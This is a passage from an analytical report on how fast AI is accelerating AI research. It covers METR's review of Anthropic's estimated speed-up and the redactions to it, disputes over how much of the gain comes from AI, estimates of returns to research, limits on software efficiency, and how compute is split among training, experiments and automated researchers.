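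Much of the acceleration is invisible from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that reading fails once unreleased models are included. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising for the same reason, from at least 1.5 in one autumn model report to about 1.7 in a later one, before METR estimated 1.9.

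### Redactions and interests

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers can see the analysis of the index but must trust METR for much of the rest.

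There is some reason for that trust. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and it disclosed facts that were awkward for both sides. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

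Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it gains from reporting fast progress. But it also had a reason to report a speed-up below 2, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher true figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

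METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

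METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, so most of the gain so far must come from people working with AI.

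In a post from 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument concerns the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the final training of a model. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and more code, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

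software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute both double relative to their old trends, software progress goes twice as fast, but if only labour doubles, it goes 1.46 times as fast. Attributing the whole gain to labour therefore overstates AI's effect. By definition, a research speed-up compares progress with and without AI at the same computing power, so the extra compute should not count, even if it results from AI's success.

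Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also attributes some of the acceleration to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. Davidson still thinks AI's contribution to research labour has turned out much larger than expected.

To calculate the effect of these disagreements, suppose the index rises *a* times as fast as before, and AI accounts for a share *q* of the extra pace. Without AI, the pace would have been 1 + (1 − *q*)(*a* − 1) times the old pace. Dividing *a* by this gives the factor by which AI sped up the index's rise.

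| Acceleration on the index | AI's share of the extra pace | Pace with AI ÷ pace without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 |

The range of 1.2 to 1.6 is well below the headline figure of 2. It could be somewhat too low because AI already helped somewhat during the baseline period. The range also leaves out the statistical uncertainty in the index. AI's contribution would be about 2.1 if we used the top of METR's confidence interval, 2.8, and a share of 80%.

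### From model progress back to researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much more productive researchers must have become to double the pace of model improvement. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so the whole increase has to come from software, which must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the measurements are uncertain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally for software progress, labour productivity has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster work also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so productivity has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the productivity gain required at present is 10 times.

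A tenfold gain in this sense would require every researcher to do everything, including thinking, ten times as fast, which is more than having ten times as many staff. Cotra finds it striking that the result is so close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report.

The agreement depends on crediting AI with nearly the whole doubling. If AI contributes a factor of 1.3 to model progress, as in the middle rows of the table, software progress needs to be only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. Squaring this gives a labour gain of roughly 2.1 to 2.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the top of METR's survey of technical workers and far below the answers from Anthropic. The public evidence is consistent with both this smaller contribution and one that accounts for nearly the whole doubling.

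The researcher who codes four times as fast produces 1.4 times as much in total. By the same steps, this makes software progress about 1.2 times as fast, and models improve only about 1.1 times as fast. A company can therefore measure a large speedup in its engineers' coding and see almost no change in its benchmark trend.

### Better measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measurements for companies, governments and outside organisations to track. They argue that no single one is reliable, and that several together can make up for each other's faults. For the extent of automation, their proposals include:

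- how researchers divide their time between activities
- how many researchers a company employs
- how it distributes its computing power between uses
- what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people
- controlled trials that compare people and AI on research work

Records of how researchers spend their time would help with the weakness of coding figures. If AI has made coding much faster, researchers should spend a smaller part of the week on it, and the records would show which work has become the new bottleneck. Spending on AI agents is harder to inflate than a survey answer, although it doesn't measure what a company gets for its money. OpenAI's November report already covers how its researchers spend their time and how its spending on agents compares with the cost of staff.

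Companies may not want to publish such figures, because competitors could learn from them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. They also want companies to track safety research separately from capabilities research, since AI may not speed up both equally.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a shorter list of figures that they think companies could feasibly share: how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient; how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI; and what share of technical advances AI produced. Outsiders could use the first to separate the effect of better research from that of bigger training runs. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress during its eleven weeks there, but Anthropic redacted them along with other evidence.

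## How much progress does additional research effort buy?

If AI doubles the amount of research a laboratory does, the laboratory's algorithms improve faster, but possibly less than twice as fast, and the gain may not last. Forecasting models usually represent this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, such as computer chips, crops and medicines:

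dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

*A* is the level of the technology, in this case software efficiency or FLOP per dollar. *R* is research effort per year, and dA/dt is how much *A* improves per year. (The full equation also has a constant, which only sets the units.) Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier improvements. If β is 0.8, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate that a given staff can achieve by 43%.

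The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people working in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress. But researchers often duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, which puts λ below 1. At λ = 0.7, doubling the staff makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Research drives progress, but as long as β is above 0, a constant staff makes slower and slower progress, so steady growth requires research effort that keeps growing.

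### Returns to research

The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research:

r = λ/β

Roughly, *r* is the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done in the field so far) doubles. This is exact if research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time. Suppose a field has had 100 researcher-years of work. If *r* is 1, the next doubling of *A* takes another 100 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 200. If *r* is 2, the two doublings take about 41 and 59. If *r* is 0.5, they take 300 and 1,200. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

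Once AI does all AI research, software progress on a fixed number of chips speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so twice as many researchers finish it in the same time as the last one. If *r* is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much research, which they finish in 71% of the time. If *r* is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much research and 35% more time.

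Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, work through cases in which the first doubling after full automation of AI research takes a month. The table gives their figures for *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 3, with two values in between.

| r | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 152 |
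| 1.25 | 30, 26, 23, 20, 17 | 117 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

Five doublings make software about 30 times as efficient. Even with *r* at 0.7, this takes less than a year, so a feedback loop that eventually slows down could still be very fast for a while. With *r* at 3, the equation gives infinite progress after 82 days, which is impossible. Returns must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits.

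Progress needs a higher *r* to accelerate when research is only partly automated, because more efficient software adds to only part of the research input. If AI does half the tasks, then under the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by 1.41. With a constant human staff and a constant share of tasks done by AI, progress accelerates only if *r* times that share exceeds 1. So *r* must exceed 1.25 when AI does 80% of the tasks, 2 when it does half, and 5 when it does a fifth. Bottlenecks raise the requirement further. In the earlier example with σ = 0.61 and abundant AI labour, the weight on AI labour was 5%, so *r* would have to exceed 20. An *r* slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that partial automation can sustain an acceleration by itself.

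### Hardware

To estimate *r* for a technology, researchers usually divide the growth rate of its output by the growth rate of research input. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson does this for computer hardware. The input is cumulative spending on semiconductor research, adjusted for inflation, and the output is FLOP per dollar.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar, per year | Growth of cumulative spending, per year | r |
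|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 (both periods together) | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson uses a value of 5.2 because AI developers run their models on graphics chips. At that value, FLOP per dollar doubles 5.2 times each time cumulative research doubles, so a single doubling of FLOP per dollar takes only about 14% more cumulative research.

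The equation predicts some of the slowdown after 2008, because spending grew more slowly. But if *r* had stayed at 7.1, FLOP per dollar would still have grown by about 38% a year, instead of 23%. Either research became less productive than the equation predicts, or something besides research had also been improving hardware before 2008.

Eth and Davidson suspect that the hardware figures are somewhat too high because the calculation includes price drops that came from factory workers gaining experience and factories growing larger, not from research. Davidson also counts research spending across the whole semiconductor industry. Research spending on AI chips alone has probably grown faster, and dividing by that larger growth rate would give a lower *r*. Much of the spending goes on costly experiments, so the figures don't show what extra researchers would achieve without more equipment.

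### Software, and a judgement that halved the estimate

Davidson had much weaker data for software. Davidson measured output using OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew by 52% a year. The input data were Tamay Besiroglu's estimates, based on how many people wrote computer vision papers and the salaries in their countries. Adjusted for inflation, this input grew by 20% a year. Dividing 52% by 20% gives an *r* of about 2.5.

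The *Takeoff speeds report* then halves this to 1.25, following the assumption in Cotra's biological anchors framework that algorithms for human-level AI improve about half as fast as algorithms for image recognition did. One reason is that researchers can quickly see whether a change has worked by using an image recognition benchmark. Cotra expected researchers to be less efficient at reducing the computation needed for something that nobody had done before. Davidson adds that people may measure progress mostly in areas where it is unusually fast. However, progress toward human-level AI could be faster than this assumes, because some improvements save more computation in large training runs than in small ones, and human-level AI might need a very large run.

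None of these arguments points to a factor of exactly two. The halving is a judgement, and it moves *r* from well above 1 to only a little above it. After full automation of AI research, each doubling would take 66% as long as the last at *r* = 2.5, and 87% as long at 1.25. In simulations that draw the uncertain values at random, Davidson lets *r* range from 0.8 to 5. (Using 2.5 as the central value would bring full automation of all cognitive work about three years closer.)

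The estimate of 2.5 was uncertain even before the halving. In Besiroglu's data, research input grew by 36% a year in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Using 42% instead of 20%, with the same growth in output, would have given an *r* of 1.2. The estimate may also be too low, because Davidson divided by the growth of annual input, while *r* is defined using cumulative input. If research effort grew more slowly before 2012, cumulative input grew by less than 20% a year, and *r* was higher than 2.5.

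### Estimates from papers and algorithms

Simple division works well if input and output have both grown exponentially for a long time, but it can mislead when λ is small or growth rates are changing. To try to improve on it, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted versions of the equation that include random variation to several data series. One covers the open-source chess program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so the statistical model had to allow for jumps as well as gradual progress.

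As Eth and Davidson report, the central estimates of *r* from this work were:

- 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4
- 0.8 for computer chess
- 1.6 for reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed rather than the computation
- 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation
- 3.5 for programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true

*GATE* uses an *r* of 1.25 for software, citing these results across different domains. This matches Davidson's value, but it comes from other data and involves no halving. *GATE* also allows for about tenfold uncertainty in the exponent for diminishing returns. If that spreads evenly around the central value, *r* could be from 0.4 to 4.

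Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the data leave *r* very uncertain. For a chess program, research input could mean the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group often grows much faster, so counting only that group gives a much lower *r*. Both measures also leave out growth in computing power for experiments. In many practical cases, no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect on progress. Research obviously does have an effect, but this result makes it hard to distinguish an *r* of 0.8 from one of 2 using the data.

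Eth and Davidson start from the estimate for computer vision and adjust it upwards. Improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, multiply the gains from better training, and they think counting these might double *r*. Counting new capabilities, as well as efficiency gains on old ones, might double it again. They also make a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of 4. Their best guess for *r* in AI software is between 1 and 4. Davidson had halved the earlier estimate two years before co-writing this report.

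More recently, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Their 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average the central values to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, or an *r* of about 1.4. They assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months and that AI takes over all AI research. With these values and assumptions, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

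That calculation depends on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas duplicated work would make the pace less than double. If λ were 0.7 and *r* stayed the same, progress would still accelerate because *r* would still be above 1, but it would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

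The most recent approach uses growth in AI companies' research spending instead of counts of authors. Cunningham and colleagues calculate *r* by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research input, which combines researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research input triples every year. They also use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Because both grow at the same rate, *r* is 1.

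Other published estimates of algorithmic progress would change this value a lot. The table shows the *r* that each estimate implies if research input triples every year and if it doubles.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r if input triples | r if input doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pre-training, small scale | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times | pre-training, largest scale | 0.8 | 1.3 |
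| 3 times | pre-training | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The estimate of a threefold gain covers only pre-training, but the staff figure covers whole companies, including people who work on later stages. An estimate for all stages would match the staff figure better. However, the two estimates that cover all stages differ by almost a factor of three, and outsiders don't know how much computation developers have used to train most models since 2024.

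Older measurements vary just as much. Those that Eth and Davidson collect include:

- image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 9 months according to Epoch AI and every 16 months according to OpenAI
- language models, where it doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months
- the game of Go, where it doubled every 4 months over a short period
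- algorithms outside AI, almost half of which hardly improved at all over several decades

They settle on a doubling time of six months for language models, which is a fourfold gain per year. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, which is a more than sixfold gain per year.

The growth of research input is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that input may therefore now be growing much faster than they assume. Their estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, so it leaves out any progress the new input has produced. Dividing it by today's growth in input would therefore underestimate *r*.

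### Progress that depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pre-training efficiency has improved by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but by only 1.5 times at small scale. Most estimates miss this difference because they treat software efficiency as a single number that multiplies computing power, whatever the size of the training run. One reason efficiency has improved faster at large scale is the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. According to Chan and colleagues, it brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small ones with little.

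Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *T* training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 100 and *A* rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If *A* then rises from 100 to 1,000, capability does not change until the developer has more computing power. Past growth in efficiency would then greatly overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. This makes the measured *r* a poor guide to a software loop, because nearly all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast.

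However, researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well with what they had, but nobody has tested how much they would find.

The single number also doesn't separate the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it. Estimates of *r* for AI mostly measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run depends on running efficiency. Eth and Davidson point out that a method which makes models smaller can improve training efficiency by the square of its effect on running efficiency, because a smaller model also needs less training data. They don't think all progress is like this, but if it were, an *r* of 1.4 for training would be only 0.7 for running. In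 image recognition, the two kinds of efficiency doubled at nearly the same pace, every 16 and 15 months. Developers can also use better training methods to make more capable models instead of ones that need less compute, but how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth is still a guess.

The threshold at *r* = 1 applies to the returns to research labour, because a software loop on fixed hardware adds only labour. The ratio that Cunningham and colleagues calculate also includes experiment compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in software progress, as in Greenblatt's formula, a combined *r* of 1 means an *r* of only 0.55 for labour, so the combined *r* would have to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software may lower this requirement by reducing the compute each experiment needs.

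### Annual and cumulative input

Because progress depends on cumulative research, faster growth in annual spending takes time to have its full effect. In Davidson's forecast, annual growth in hardware research spending rises from about 5% to 17%. With *r* at 5.2, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow by 88% a year, doubling about every nine months. But when spending has long grown by 5% a year, cumulative spending is 20 times current annual spending, so a few years of faster growth add little to the total.

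| Years after the change | Growth of cumulative spending, per year | Growth of FLOP per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% | 32 months |
| 5 | 8% | 44% | 19 months |
| 10 | 12% | 61% | 14 months |
| 20 | 16% | 82% | 10 months |

This is why the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that hardware would take more than ten years to start improving at the new pace. A sudden jump in spending would speed up progress sooner. If annual spending doubled overnight, the growth rate of cumulative spending would immediately rise from 5% to 10%. Davidson worries that the Full Takeoff Model is too conservative because it leaves out such a jump.

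The delay is much shorter in software, where research effort has grown faster, so matching all past effort at the current rate would take less time. If research input triples every year, it would take only about 11 months.

AI that takes over some research tasks can also cause a sudden jump in research input. If AI permanently doubles the input, progress is twice as fast at first, but researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, so the pace gradually falls back towards what it would have been. Suppose that human effort in software research has long grown by 25% a year and will continue to, that λ is 1, and that this effort alone would lead to full automation in ten years. If AI doubles research input from the start, full automation takes 7.5 years. That saves 2.5 years, half of the five years that a permanently doubled pace of progress would save.

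This doubling can save at most 2.8 years, however much work is left, because growth in human effort would double research input in that time anyway. If research input would triple every year without AI's help, the doubling can save less than eight months. AI can save more time only if its contribution keeps growing.

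## How much more efficient can AI software become?

In the growth equation for research, software can improve forever, but real software must have a limit because any capability takes at least some computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the example of a basic calculator, which will never match a top human expert, however good its program is.

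The limit on software efficiency for a given capability depends on the least computation that could ever train a system to have it. If developers now need 10^28 FLOP and the minimum is 10^22, training can become a million times more efficient. Running the trained system has its own minimum, which may be closer or further away. *GATE* notes that for a fair number of standard algorithms, running time already grows as slowly with problem size as theory allows. Nobody has a comparable result for training an AI system to do the work of an AI researcher.

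Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more capable better software could make AI using the same amount of computation. They think the possible reduction in the computation needed for a given capability could be much smaller, since nobody could train human-level AI with the computation that GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. The date of full automation depends on the possible gain in capability, because full automation requires capabilities that no present model has.

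### How models represent the ceiling

The simplest method is to let software improve at its usual pace until it reaches a maximum and then stop. More often, modellers make progress slow down on the way. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by the fraction of the room that is left:

growth of S = growth without a ceiling × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

*S* is software efficiency, S_0 is its value at the start of 2025, and S_max is its ceiling. If S_max is four orders of magnitude above S_0, growth is half of what it would otherwise be once *S* has risen by two orders of magnitude, and a quarter once it has risen by three.

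Davidson and Houlden reduce the returns to research, *r*, instead. Each doubling of software efficiency subtracts the same amount from *r*, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research and holds computing power fixed, so progress speeds up only while *r* is above 1. With their median starting value of 1.2, *r* falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. Their median ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, so the acceleration ends after slightly less than two orders of magnitude, long before software gets near the ceiling.

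This steady decline is an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall much sooner if further improvements require enormous experiments, or they might not fall until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

### The values in two forecasting models

According to *GATE*, Davidson based the Full Takeoff Model's limit on software efficiency on the human brain. Open Philanthropy's summary of the model gives a best guess that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore be 12 orders of magnitude more efficient than 2020 software. Developers could then automate all cognitive work with a smaller training run than some they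 had done by 2023.

*GATE* has a much lower ceiling. Its parameter list gives a default of 10,000 times the efficiency of 2025 software, although the explanation that follows gives 100,000. Users can set any value from 50 to 100 million. Besides the comparison with the brain, the default rests on two rough arguments. One is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and seem more likely than not to do so again.

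The other argument rests on an estimate of the minimum computation needed to train a leading image classifier. The estimate starts from a theoretical result on how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly. *GATE* multiplies 1,000 image classes by 40 dimensions to get 40,000 parameters, and allows 400 pieces of data per image. At six operations per parameter per piece of data, training would take about 10^11 FLOP. Training the real classifier took 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so there would be room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement in efficiency.

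However, this calculation uses only one image per class. If the model had to fit all of the roughly 1.3 million images in the standard training set, the same formula would give about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, leaving room for only 4.4 orders of magnitude of efficiency improvement. That is close to the default, but the calculation is weak evidence because its result depends heavily on how many images the model must fit.

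### A comparison with human learning

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much room for efficiency gains will be left when AI can first do all AI research. They assume that developers train this AI with 10^28 FLOP. Human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the AI would learn four orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

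They then estimate how far human learning is from the ceiling by listing ways an AI system could learn better than a person.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of data relevant to AI research | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
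| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about four orders of magnitude and the high figures to about 14. Davidson and Houlden reduce 14 to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

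The three rows about data account for 8.5 of the 14 orders of magnitude at the high end. The largest gain is based on the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, which says a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each of its parameters. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data per second, takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. If the law applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could do as well with four to five orders of magnitude less computation. But the brain may follow a completely different law, and a second of sight and sound contains much more information than a piece of text. Developers would also need to obtain the extra data, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that generating good data may take a lot of computation, which would cancel some of the gain.

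The other four rows have even less evidence. For example, the brain can only adjust a connection using signals from nearby, while an AI system can adjust its whole network at once. This is a good reason to expect some gain, but it doesn't show whether the gain is threefold or a hundredfold. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty.

Past progress gives some reason to doubt the higher figures. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance by a factor of 700, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, a gain of 6 orders of magnitude would take 15 years and a gain of 16 would take 39. The comparison is imperfect because it uses the computation needed to reproduce an old capability, and there may be less room to reduce that than the computation needed for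 new capabilities.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. This agrees with the range above but only weakly confirms it, because Forethought published both estimates.

### Ceilings on single components

Some parts of an AI system are close to limits that are easy to calculate. For example, if a kernel (a low-level routine that carries out a particular calculation on a chip) already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. All the improvements together can produce a much larger gain, as the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 shows.

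A component can also stop mattering before it reaches its own ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*A* is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computation instead of working time. Suppose each process initially uses half of the computation, and AI helps researchers double the efficiency of the second process every three months but doesn't help them improve the first.

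| Quarter | Total cost at the end (start = 100) | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 53.1 | 6% |

AI contributes as much to the second process in the fourth quarter as in the first, but by then that process makes up only 6% of the cost. The system cannot become more than twice as efficient unless the first process improves too.

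Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a "growth spurt". While it lasts, it can look like self-sustaining acceleration: AI improves one component, which makes the next AI system better, which then improves the component faster. They expect these spurts because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. It may help most with changes that take few resources to test, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with a new architecture (the basic design of the neural network). A few quarters of fast progress are therefore weak evidence that it will last, unless the progress includes the parts that take a lot of resources to test.

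Some gains don't limit each other in this way. If one improvement halves the size of the model and another halves the operations per parameter, together they cut the computation to a quarter. Researchers can also replace a component that has reached its limit, since a new architecture may not need the old kernel. The whole system can therefore become much more efficient than the limits of its current parts suggest.

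### Does the ceiling matter before full automation?

In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden start the simulation before AI can do all AI research. AI's boost to software progress begins at 10% and grows over five years. Because software will improve before AI can do all the research, they add three orders of magnitude to the distance between the starting software efficiency and its limit. The resulting range is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude, with a median of 14.

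These distances can be used in a simple example. Suppose that software has to improve by three orders of magnitude before AI can do all AI research, and that it would improve by half an order of magnitude a year if there were no ceiling. Under the rule in *GATE*, the time this takes is

(X / 0.5) × ln(X / (X − 3)) years

where *X* is the distance to the ceiling in orders of magnitude. Suppose also that full automation of AI research makes the underlying pace eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median guess. The example leaves out any further change in that pace.

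| Distance to the ceiling at the start | Years until full automation of AI research | Months to gain three more orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 6.0 | 9 |
| 19 | 6.5 | 12 |
| 14 | 6.8 | 13 |
| 9 | 7.3 | 19 |
| 4 | 11.1 | never |

Lowering the ceiling on software efficiency gains from 19 to 9 orders of magnitude delays full automation of AI research by about nine months, or 12%. After full automation, the next three orders of magnitude take 58% longer, and the remaining room for improvement falls from 16 orders of magnitude to 6. A distant ceiling therefore has little effect while automation is partial, but it largely determines how much software can improve afterwards.

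A ceiling only four orders of magnitude away, the default in *GATE*, delays full automation by about five years. Nearly all of this delay comes from assuming that progress slows gradually. If software instead improved at full speed until it reached the ceiling, full automation would still take only six years. With a nearby ceiling, the timeline therefore depends heavily on how early the slowdown begins, and past data provide little evidence about that.

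A nearby ceiling can also increase how many years partial automation saves. If AI doubled the underlying pace from the start, it would halve the time to full automation in every row of the table. That would save 3.3 years with the ceiling at 19 and 5.5 years with the ceiling at 4, because full automation takes longer to reach when the ceiling is closer.

This holds only if software has to provide all the progress. In *GATE*, automating every task in the economy takes about 11 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run at the start of 2025. With the default ceiling, software can provide at most four of these. Running models for longer can make up for another 2.5, and the remaining four or so have to come from cheaper chips and larger budgets.

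## How should computing power be split among training, experiments and automated researchers?

A developer has three uses for computing power when it builds AI. Training produces the next model. Experiments test research ideas, usually on smaller models. Inference compute runs the AI systems that work as researchers. (The developer also needs chips to serve customers, whose payments help fund the rest.)

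Training, experiments and automated researchers compete for the same chips, so running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for the experiments they design. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a developer moves a fifth of its experiment chips to running AI researchers, the loss of experiments alone slows software progress by 10%. The AI researchers have to add 20% to research labour to make up for that.

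The price of running automated researchers doesn't reflect the computing power they take from training and experiments. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimated in 2023 that renting enough chips to match a human brain would cost about $10 an hour, far less than a researcher's pay. But Davidson adds that high demand for AI could push chip prices back up, and chip supply would then limit how many AI systems people can run.

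### The rule for a best split

A split is best when the last unit of computing power is worth the same in every use. If the last unit is worth more in experiments than in training, the developer gains by moving chips from training to experiments until the two values are equal.

Suppose that a developer has 100 units of computing power for the year, and that the effective compute of its next model is proportional to

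T × E^0.6 × K^0.4

*T* is training compute, *E* is experiment compute and *K* is the compute that runs AI researchers. Doubling *T* doubles effective compute directly, while *E* and *K* raise it by improving the algorithms.

| Training | Experiments | AI researchers | Gain from one more unit in each use | Effective compute (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 1.25%, 5%, 5% | 64 |
| 33 | 33 | 33 | 3%, 1.8%, 1.2% | 87 |
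| 50 | 30 | 20 | 2%, 2%, 2% | 100 |

With this type of formula, the best share for each use is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. An equal split is quite far from the best one but does only 13% worse, so a developer doesn't need to get the split exactly right.

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version. When a company gets its research at the lowest possible cost, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Even if companies misjudge these percentages, their spending still shows what they believe them to be.

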